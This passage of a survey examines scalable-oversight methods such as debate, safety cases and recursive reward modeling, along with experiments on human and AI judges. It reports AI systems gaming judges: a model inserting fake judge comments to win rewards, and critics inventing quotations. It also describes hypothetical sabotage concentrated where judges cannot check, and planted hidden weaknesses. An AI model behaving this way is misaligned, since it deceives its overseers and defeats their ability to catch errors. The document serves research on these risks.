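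4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the next claim.
5. In each round, the judge compares Bob's estimate for the current claim with what his estimates for its subclaims imply. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction.
6. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with the human oracle's answer.

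In the logic example, exactly one of the four claims is false. Bob can say that the first is 75% likely to be true, that the second has a two-thirds chance if the first is true, and that the third has a one-half chance if the first two are true. If the first three are all true, the fourth must be false, so its chance is zero. Multiplying these probabilities gives zero, which is consistent with Bob's view that the conclusion is false. If Alice bets that 75% is too low, then in the last round she would gain 0.25 three times out of four and lose 0.75 one time in four, so on average she gains nothing. To profit from the lie, she would have to know something about where the flaw is.

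In the original game, Alice wins if Bob can't find her mistake, but in this version she earns almost nothing unless she can show that Bob's doubts are misplaced. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two main results, where L is the length of the question and ε is a tolerance for errors in the estimates.

- Completeness: if Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable (explained below), she can earn an average of at least (1 − ε)/L by being honest, whatever Bob does.
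- Soundness: for any strategy of Alice's, some Bob with limited extra computing power can hold her average payoff to at most p/L + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more.

Alice therefore earns close to 1/L if she is always honest and close to nothing if she always lies. The stakes rise every round so that an honest Alice can recover earlier losses once Bob's estimates stop being consistent. For ε = 0.1 and the setting used in the main theorem, they rise 80-fold per round.

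Another theorem shows that when Alice commits to her strategy first and her arguments meet the completeness conditions on nearly all questions, she answers correctly in equilibrium more than 1 − 4ε of the time. This is more than 60% for ε = 0.1 and more than 96% for ε = 0.01. A smaller ε requires more subclaims per round, and the bound on Bob's work grows exponentially with their number. Ignoring an unstated constant factor, ε = 0.1 requires at least 80 subclaims per round, which contributes a factor of 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, to the bound. A trained Bob might need far less work than this upper bound. But "efficient" here describes only how the work grows as questions get longer with ε fixed, not whether the amount of work is practical.

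The proof also doesn't show how to train Bob. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, and the authors say nobody could run that procedure in practice. It also builds him from Alice's own abilities, so he has access to everything she knows. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving wrote that this part of the argument would not hold if Alice were a stronger or very different model. Soundness therefore depends on its own linking premise, that Alice can't know about a flaw and hide it from Bob.

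### Stability and independent evidence

An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims cause even smaller errors about its conclusion. More exactly, if every subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. Long chains of reasoning fail this test. If a conclusion requires all 100 steps to be true and the probability of each falls from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 37%. Without stability, Bob could deny a true conclusion and hide his error by dividing it into small errors about many subclaims.

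Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety. Alice may go unrewarded for an honest argument if it is unstable, but instability doesn't help her if she is dishonest.

This changes if the stability comes from voting, where each question to the oracle is replaced with several that provide separate evidence on the same point, and the majority answer is used. If three pieces of evidence are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But the protocol now rewards Alice for being right about the majority answers, which match the original answers only if the evidence is independent enough. Independence therefore becomes a linking premise for safety. The paper acknowledges this, and also says that the protocol does not check independence and that no amount of questioning the oracle could confirm it.

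A small correlation is enough to undo most of the benefit of voting. Score each of n votes as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of one vote and r the correlation between any two. The variance of their average is

v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average of m independent votes would have variance v/m. Setting this equal to the variance for n correlated votes gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the number of independent votes that would give the same variance. As n grows, m approaches 1/r.

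| Votes (n) | Worth in independent votes if r = 0.01 | Worth if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 10.0 |

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* shows that with a correlation of 0.01, even a billion votes are worth no more than 100 independent ones, and that the worst case is worse than this. Suppose that all the evidence relies on one source, and that 1% of the time the source is mistaken and every piece is wrong. Each piece then looks 99% reliable when checked alone, but the majority is still wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces there are.

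The post also uses a standard inequality to bound how often the majority is wrong when correlations are weaker. If each vote is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation between votes is r = 0.01, the majority of a very large number of votes can be wrong about 0.6% of the time. With 100 independent votes, the chance would be less than one in 10²⁰. So describing the correlated votes as "worth 100 votes" is accurate for the variance but can greatly overstate how reliable the majority is.

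Shared mistakes seem likely when one model, or a family of similar models, produces all the evidence. The post suggests using past debates to estimate how correlated the mistakes are, and distrusting the vote when the correlation is too high. However, an adversary could behave well until it had built up a good record.

### How much the new protocol resolves

In the same online discussion, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the result should do little to change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why, and whether she had already known that obfuscation threatened only completeness or thought that Bob's refutations took too much computation to matter in practice.

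Barnes answered that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post, and that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough for soundness, but she and Christiano had wanted a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are equally long and fragile. She noted that the stability condition excludes any proof that needs every step to be correct.

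Barnes seems right on this point. Prover-estimator debate fails by leaving some truths unrewarded rather than by accepting falsehoods, which is a gain for safety. But an AI system that knows something important and has only a fragile argument for it still can't earn a reward for saying so. Brown-Cohen and Irving likewise write that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

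That is partly an empirical matter, and Pfau proposed a way to study it. Debaters who can see a textbook proof would try to convince a judge who can't see the proof that it does or doesn't use a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest one would then have to appeal to what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence of that. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline.

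In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI summer symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of the protocol. Both players began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and Guan and Hou also tried versions with three and eight billion. The models debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about passages of up to several thousand words, and larger commercial models stood in for the human oracle.

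Neither player learned reliably. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his estimates were often close to 50% even though he could read the passage. Alice's average reward was mostly negative in the main experiment and near zero with the larger models. Many of her subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't reliably produce behaviour that models can learn, and that the cause is structural and not just a lack of scale. Their experiment doesn't establish that the cause is structural. A measure of how far training had moved Alice from her starting point stayed almost flat. Since she had hardly learned to respond to the rewards, her behaviour is little evidence of whether the rewards are right. Guan and Hou also trained Bob directly on correct labels instead of on the game's payoffs. They list small models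 and shallow debates among their limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that a straightforward implementation with small models can fail before obfuscation arises.

### One prover instead of two

Chen and colleagues drop the second debater, so they no longer need to assume that the two are evenly matched. Shamir's single-prover method fails with an oracle because it turns logic into algebra, so that "A and B" becomes A × B. The verifier then tests the prover's claims at random numbers, where two different polynomials rarely agree. A human oracle can't take part in this test. A lawyer asked whether the clauses in a contract are valid, for example, can't judge a number that doesn't stand for any clause.

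Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol works for every computation with an oracle. The intuition is that if a result depends on 10,000 human judgements and one wrong judgement would change it, a verifier who checks only 100 of them will usually miss the error.

Most of Chen and colleagues' protocols therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that a small fraction of wrong answers doesn't change its result. In one protocol, the prover first commits to a full list of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. The prover then uses a known cryptographic method to show that these answers lead to the claimed result. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random and asks the oracle those questions.

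If the result can tolerate 1% wrong answers, the verifier asks 200 questions, however long the list is. A list with more than 1% wrong answers would pass this check at most 13% of the time, and five independent rounds would bring that below 0.005%. This version protects only against provers with feasible computing power, because a stronger one might break the cryptography. The paper also gives a slower protocol that is secure against any prover. If a simple enough polynomial can describe the oracle, a single question is enough, and the paper suggests that a database could be encoded this way.

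Robustness plays a different role here than stability does in prover-estimator debate. If the computation is not robust, a prover can insert one decisive wrong answer and probably get a false result accepted, so soundness depends on robustness. Chen and colleagues state this assumption and consider it natural because people make mistakes anyway. They suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but that again requires the answers not to share the same mistakes.

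They have not tested which real oversight tasks are robust enough. Their verifier also needs a description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. They leave open how to verify a task that people don't know how to do.

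## The human judge as the standard of truth in debate

The theorems on debate treat the human oracle's answers as correct. Anyone relying on debate in practice has to defend that assumption, along with others about training and deployment. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a full defence would have to contain. They wrote it for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

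### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman AI system that does AI research inside an AI company. One copy discusses ideas with the developers but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on a task that would take people a week or two. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. They ask only AI research questions that don't involve value judgements. Buhl and colleagues focus on the danger that the system will sabotage the research by returning false results.

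The company trains the system by debate before deployment and continues afterwards. Debates test every answer and action, and the company retrains the model at regular intervals. The finished paper must pass a stricter test, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times. The developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

The safety case rests on four claims:

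1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher figure, ε, during deployment.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. Training can only reinforce moves that a debater tries. If Bob notices a flaw in Alice's argument but never mentions it, he never earns the reward for exposing it, and the two could settle into a pattern that looks like an equilibrium. The developer therefore needs evidence that no untried strategy would have earned much more. One suggestion is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob, to see whether her reward falls. If it hardly does, she probably wasn't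 benefiting from flaws he left unexposed. But the test would give the same result if Bob kept holding back. Buhl and colleagues write that they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees, and call this a major gap.

The second claim links winning debates to being honest. Honesty here means giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the system. The first claim is only that the debaters play well, which means winning the judge's verdict. If we replace "makes mistakes" with "gives answers the judge rejects", the second claim becomes easy to support, but the fourth no longer follows, because a paper can win every debate and still be false.

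The linking premise requires that the protocol not reward obfuscated arguments, and that human judgements be reliable enough, on the questions that reach them, to reward correct answers. For the first condition, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate and its stability condition. Buhl and colleagues state both conditions and say that nobody can currently make a strong alignment argument from the sketch.

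### Why the stakes have to be low

The case allows the system to make some mistakes, which is reasonable only if no single mistake can do much harm. Let ρ be the most harm one decision can do, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system would be at most about ρk√T, ignoring a constant factor. The average loss per decision would approach zero as T grew.

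Debate doesn't give a perfect signal, so the bound has a second term:

ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term covers the mistakes that remain at equilibrium. Retraining doesn't remove them, because the debate game gives the system no reason to change. Over a long deployment, the average loss per decision could therefore stay near ρε′. If a bad decision wastes at most an hour of work and ε′ is 1%, that loss is 36 seconds per decision. If one bad decision could let a dangerous system escape, a 1% error rate would mean about one such decision in every hundred.

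For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the remaining errors, that the system might save them for cases where the judge can't catch it and use each one to do as much harm as possible. They argue that successful sabotage would still require some number Z of bad actions within one run, and that the system can't carry out that many. They describe this last step as a straightforward calculation of how many bad actions to expect.

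Relying on an average error rate seems less straightforward if the system can choose when to err. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and the error rate is 1%, so the average run has ten bad actions. If errors occur independently, the chance of 50 in one run is less than one in 10¹⁸. But a system that took 50 bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same error rate. The developer would need a limit that holds for each run, or a setting where Z is very large. Buhl and colleagues do consider coordination between runs, which is why the developers reset the datacentre each time.

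They also accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings. They hope that early systems, under careful conditions, could do the alignment research that later systems will need.

### Whether people's answers lead to the truth

Nobody can check the second claim directly by comparing the system's answers with the truth, since the whole difficulty is that people can't judge those answers. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare them with an imaginary computation, M. It would generate every possible argument and counterargument at every stage and ask a human judge, or a model that simulates one, to settle the end of every path. Irving, one of the sketch's authors, writes H for the human answers and M(H) for the computation that uses them. No one could afford to run it, but it divides the problem into two questions:

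- Is M(H) safe, given the mistakes that people make?
- Does debate training produce a system that gives the same answers as M(H)?

The theorems about limited debaters address the second question. A better protocol can bring a system closer to M(H), but if M(H) is wrong, the system will then reproduce the error more faithfully.

Buhl and colleagues give several reasons why M(H) might be wrong. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument behind them, as when a researcher correctly senses which project will work. More worryingly, a false claim may have an argument that looks sound at every point where a person checks it. A debater could call a test "reliable" in one subclaim because repeated runs agree, and in another because it measures the right thing. A judge who sees only one subclaim at a time would find nothing to object to. Cross-examination can expose the change in meaning, but prover-estimator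 debate doesn't include it.

H itself can also contain errors. Random errors should average out over training, but systematic ones won't, and debaters could learn to steer towards them. Training also uses a model that simulates human judges, so a developer has to show that people are accurate enough and that the model imitates them accurately enough. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest giving judges better tools, carefully choosing the number and type of judges, and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

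Irving has explored a version of that last idea for errors whose location nobody knows. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction δ of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Bob may then overrule the human oracle:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction δ of the questions drawn from μ.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

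If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors in any fraction δ of the answers. Bob's rule could be far too large to write down, so a saved copy of Bob can apply it instead. The judge tests the copy on questions sampled from μ to check that it doesn't overrule people too often. However, the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

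If μ covers the questions people normally meet, they may be wrong on only 1% of them, but trained debaters may produce very unusual questions that all fall within that 1%. μ can instead cover the questions that debaters actually produce, but then δ has to describe how often people are wrong about unusual questions, which is harder to know.

The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could establish δ by experiment when many of the questions we want people to answer have no known answers to check against. Irving suggested two options. In some cases, a team of experts with plenty of time could produce more accurate answers, which would give some idea of δ if μ is also known, but knowing μ is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise δ until the protocol stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option isn't great. It finds the largest error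 rate that a useful protocol can tolerate, and people's actual error rate could be higher. The first option is better, but it treats the experts' answers as the truth, so it would miss any mistake they share with everyone else.

Even a small δ may give Bob too much power. Suppose the oracle can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. If Bob sees the topic before choosing his rule, he can mark every relevant question, and Alice gets no help from the oracle on the program under debate.

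### How experiments score judges

Experiments can partly answer whether judges are good enough. Researchers usually give judges questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges don't, then count how often the judges are right. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an influential version known as sandwiching, in which non-experts use an AI system to try to match experts' conclusions. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups, and the experts grade the results.

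A judge's accuracy in debate means little without a baseline. One baseline is the judge's accuracy without help. Another is accuracy with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Researchers often assign the system the wrong answer in half of the cases. In open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to argue for.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of earlier work. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. Later studies found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used this set-up with science-fiction stories, and people judged better than the language models of the time. But when the judge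 had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat a judge working alone. This suggests that debate had helped mainly by giving judges facts they lacked.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words, and neither had a text hidden from the judge. Human judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. About half of them started with a false general belief about the topic. AI models judged the same debates, and the table shows their results when the researchers gave them no beliefs in advance.

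| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Human judges' accuracy rose by 16 points after debate, from 38 right answers out of 92 to 53. Another group's accuracy fell slightly under consultancy, from 51.25% to 48.75%. Carro and colleagues conclude that the results support debate with human judges. However, the judges in the debate group started below chance, and someone tossing a coin would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time. The experiment shows that debate moved people away from false beliefs, but it is weak evidence that they ended up much better than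 chance.

Some ways of combining the verdicts did better. When small groups voted, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.83% to 65.28%. Individual judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. An overseer could keep only the confident verdicts, but would then have no verdict on most questions.

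Debaters trained to win may look for weaknesses in the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. One AI debater accused the true culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or reordering the evidence so that an early impression would stick. Each of 369 people judged one debate, and some read an unaltered version.

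The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards that side and none away from it, so 8.6 points is not an estimate for manipulative debates in general. But training a debater against a judge would involve a similar selection, with far more attempts. Only one side in each debate used the rewriting. If both did, the effects might cancel out, but training would still have rewarded both debaters for something unrelated to the truth.

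Judges may also trust the system too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied simpler methods than debate and told people that an AI system was right most of the time, but not always. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list from GPT-4 of things to look up.

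The group with the list was right 73% of the time, and the group without it 74%. Both could have scored 75% by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. Another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which 192 people answered four questions each, came closer to debate. Before questioning GPT-3.5, some participants read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers stress that their results apply only to these simple methods and offer little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

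The comparison with simple acceptance matters for every experiment of this kind. If a model is right 99% of the time, a judge who accepts everything scores 99% and catches no errors. Overall accuracy can therefore rise as models improve, even while oversight gets worse. Experiments need to score judges separately on the cases where the model is wrong.

### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so AI models would probably judge most training debates. When Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges without giving them beliefs in advance, debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2. The researchers suspect that the models had already learned many of the facts from their training data, leaving debate little to add. When they instructed the models to hold true or false beliefs, debate significantly helped GPT-4o (from 53.79% to 60.86%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from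 50.25% to 60.1%), but not the other three. Given these mixed results, they warn against assuming that debate's benefits extend to AI judges.

For training, however, the accuracy of the final verdict matters more than the improvement. Without assigned beliefs, the five commercial models reached final accuracies between 79% and 96%, well above the 57.6% for people. That advantage may disappear on questions that no one has answered, because the models would have no learned facts to draw on.

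Using several copies of the same model didn't solve the problem. Carro and colleagues also had AI judges with assigned beliefs discuss each debate in panels. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the difference may not be due to the models alone.

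Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. A stronger model attempted a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the stronger model defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks, which software tests could check, and 120 visual puzzles with exact solutions. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages their performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

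Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. For one of the three, the gain fell to about 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Where debate raised the score, judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

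Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B, one of the unsuccessful judges, checked the work in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Because they tested only five pairs of models, they treat their explanation as a hypothesis, but it shows how a critic could weaken oversight by giving the judge a reason to stop checking the work.

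The judge does even less in *disagreement resolution*, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose as an alternative to debate. Two models that disagree look for the point on which their disagreement turns, and either can change its answer. The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. The average results were:

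| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Each model argues separately, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The better model of each pair was right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so the new method did slightly worse than using that model's initial answers. Debate did no better than choosing between the two models' answers at random.

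The models nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, so its acceptance is almost no evidence that an answer is right. The method's accuracy comes from the two models, which Jiang and colleagues assume are generally honest. Two dishonest models could agree on a false answer, and the judge would very likely accept it.

### What happens during training

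None of these experiments trained a model on the judge's verdicts, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their main concern was reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers withheld the known correct answers from training, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

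In the baseline, the model soon learned to deceive the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's rewards rose while the model's accuracy fell. The judge's responses also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Under debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when training used the right answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the small gain of two points over the baseline, because without known answers, developers couldn't tell when the baseline model had peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training.

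These benefits depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. With a weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made this judge more accurate, although the solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations.

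This is evidence against the simplest hope behind debate, that competition alone will favour the truth. It is also better evidence for debate than the earlier experiments, since it shows that a critic can protect a fixed, weaker judge through long training. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the usual level. But they only prompted the model to mislead, and did not test one that had learned to do so and had its own reasons to continue.

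### Questions without an answer key

All of these experiments need an answer key. Carro and colleagues wrote theirs and did not have experts verify it. Liu and colleagues used the published solutions to the stories, and the others used software tests or reference answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) introduces a more general score for how far a method favours telling the truth over deception, but using it also requires knowing which answers are true.

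Developers want debate for questions that have no answer key. If they had a key, they could train on it directly, as Kenton and colleagues point out, and wouldn't need a judge. The datacentre in the safety case would work on research questions that nobody has answered yet.

We can still learn something from bad results about questions nobody can mark. A judge who falls for jargon in a detective story will probably fall for it in a research paper. Good results are harder to extend to these questions, because we must also assume that judges make mistakes no more often on them. That assumption is doubtful because the two kinds of question differ. Mathematics problems have a single answer, which a judge can often work out again. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be much harder to recognise on questions without such an answer. A system could also behave well wherever people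 can check it and make errors only where they can't. Buhl and colleagues try to guard against this possibility with their low-stakes setting.

The same difficulty affects the remedies. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test whether the critic is better than the judge on the kind of problem they care about before using debate to reward a model. But to run that test, developers would need to know which solutions are right. They would also need an answer key to measure whether a word limit has made the judge's verdicts more accurate, though they can see without one that a critic is winning every debate.

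Sandwiching extends the range of questions researchers can use, since only the experts need to know the answers. Using more time and expertise, as Irving suggested, extends it further. Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates in fields such as mathematics. In other fields, they would check whether human judgements look reasonable and avoid known biases, though they note that this could miss unknown ones.

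## Recursive reward modeling: the assumption that judging is easier than doing

A developer could give a judge an AI assistant instead of having two AI systems argue in front of the judge. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, which trains such assistants in stages, with each one helping people judge the next. Its safety depends on what people can conclude when they and their assistant have looked for flaws and found none.

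### From one agent to the next

In ordinary reward modeling, a person gives feedback on some of an agent's attempts at a task, for example by saying which of two attempts is better, and a reward model learns to predict that feedback. Meanwhile, the agent keeps practising, and the reward model scores its attempts. The person doesn't have to judge every attempt or know how to do the task, but does have to recognise a good result.

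That fails when people can't judge the result. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, large corporate networks, and the delayed effects of putting a new gene into an ecosystem. For such tasks they would repeat the procedure:

1. Train an agent, A₁, by reward modeling on a task that people can judge unaided.
2. Let A₁ help people judge a harder task, and train A₂ on the judgements they make with its help.
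3. Let A₂ help people judge the work of A₃, and so on.

Suppose we want A₂ to write fantasy novels. Scoring each draft would mean reading a whole book. Helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could tell whether a helper had done one of these jobs well.

The helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge. The checks also have to cover everything that matters, because training can make any unchecked aspect worse. A novel that scores well on plot, grammar and character could still be plagiarized. Leike and colleagues hope that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could point out what is missing.

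Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow from one stage to the next. Suppose each stage adds an error of 1% and also inherits the previous stage's error, multiplied by some factor. If the factor is one half, the total never exceeds 2%, but if it is 1.5, the total reaches 13% at the fifth stage and 75% at the ninth. They write that if someone could show that errors stay bounded, one could argue that every agent in the series is aligned, much as mathematicians prove a statement about all whole numbers by induction.

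### A plan and its worst weakness

Jan Leike, the paper's lead author, gave a simple illustration in an online discussion. A₂ proposes a plan, x. A₁ names the largest weakness in the plan, y. A person judges whether y is really a weakness and how serious it is, then passes or fails the plan. If φ(x, y) means that plan x deserves to pass despite y, a good plan is one for which

∀y φ(x, y)

so it deserves to pass whatever weakness anyone names. A₂ tries to find such a plan, and A₁ tries to find a y that defeats it. As in debate, the one y that the person considers can stand in for the rest only if A₁ has named the worst.

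A seriously flawed plan gets through unless A₁ finds and reports the flaw and the person recognises it. Suppose A₁ finds 90% of serious flaws and reports 90% of those it finds, and the person recognises 95% of those it reports. Then 23% of the flawed plans get through. Even a person who recognised every reported flaw would let 19% through.

Training A₁ on the person's feedback corrects only some of its mistakes. The person can mark A₁ down for reporting a weakness that isn't real, but usually doesn't know when A₁ has overlooked a real one.

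### Three claims in one assumption

Leike and colleagues openly state their main assumption about judging, which is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They note that judging a bare answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as working it out, but they expect the assumption to hold again if the agent also has to explain its answer.

The assumption can mean at least three things:

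- Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.
- Noticing that a piece of work has some flaw is easier than producing good work.
- If nobody has reported a flaw, there isn't one.

There is good support for the claim that checking a flaw is easier than finding it. A programmer who is told that a function crashes on an empty list can run it on one. Leike and colleagues cite the widespread belief that P and NP differ, which would mean that for many problems a solution is quick to check but slow to find. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato give a precise version for software, which is that finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking supplied ones.

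Noticing that something is wrong is often, but not always, easier than doing good work. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and customers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, though reviewing a paper takes about 12 hours and writing one typically takes over 1,000. But two committees would agree 62.5% of the time even by accepting a quarter of papers at random, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

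Leike also lists exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether the pills contain what the label claims, so many low-quality products are sold. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether scrambled data encodes one is very hard. He adds that work designed to fool an evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. For example, an AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it.

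The safety argument infers that a plan has no serious weakness because the person and the helper found none, and concludes that people can safely carry it out. Knowing only that the plan passed their review would not support that conclusion. The 2018 assumption that judging is easier than doing doesn't justify the inference, because it only compares the difficulty of the two tasks. Judging a plan could take a tenth of the skill needed to write it and still be beyond everyone available. Leike and colleagues come closest to stating the missing premise when they require evaluation to cover every aspect of the work.

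In 2022 Leike described a stricter rule that relies less on this premise. Suppose an agent writes code that works only if a certain number is prime, and offers no evidence that it is. The helper can point out that the evidence is missing, and the developers then discard the code, even if the number is prime. This rule loses some good work, and someone must still notice that the code depends on the number and correctly judge any evidence the agent does provide.

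### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that verification is not generally easier than generation. He thinks people get the opposite impression by looking at problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. If P and NP differ, it follows only that solutions that are easy to check can be harder to find.

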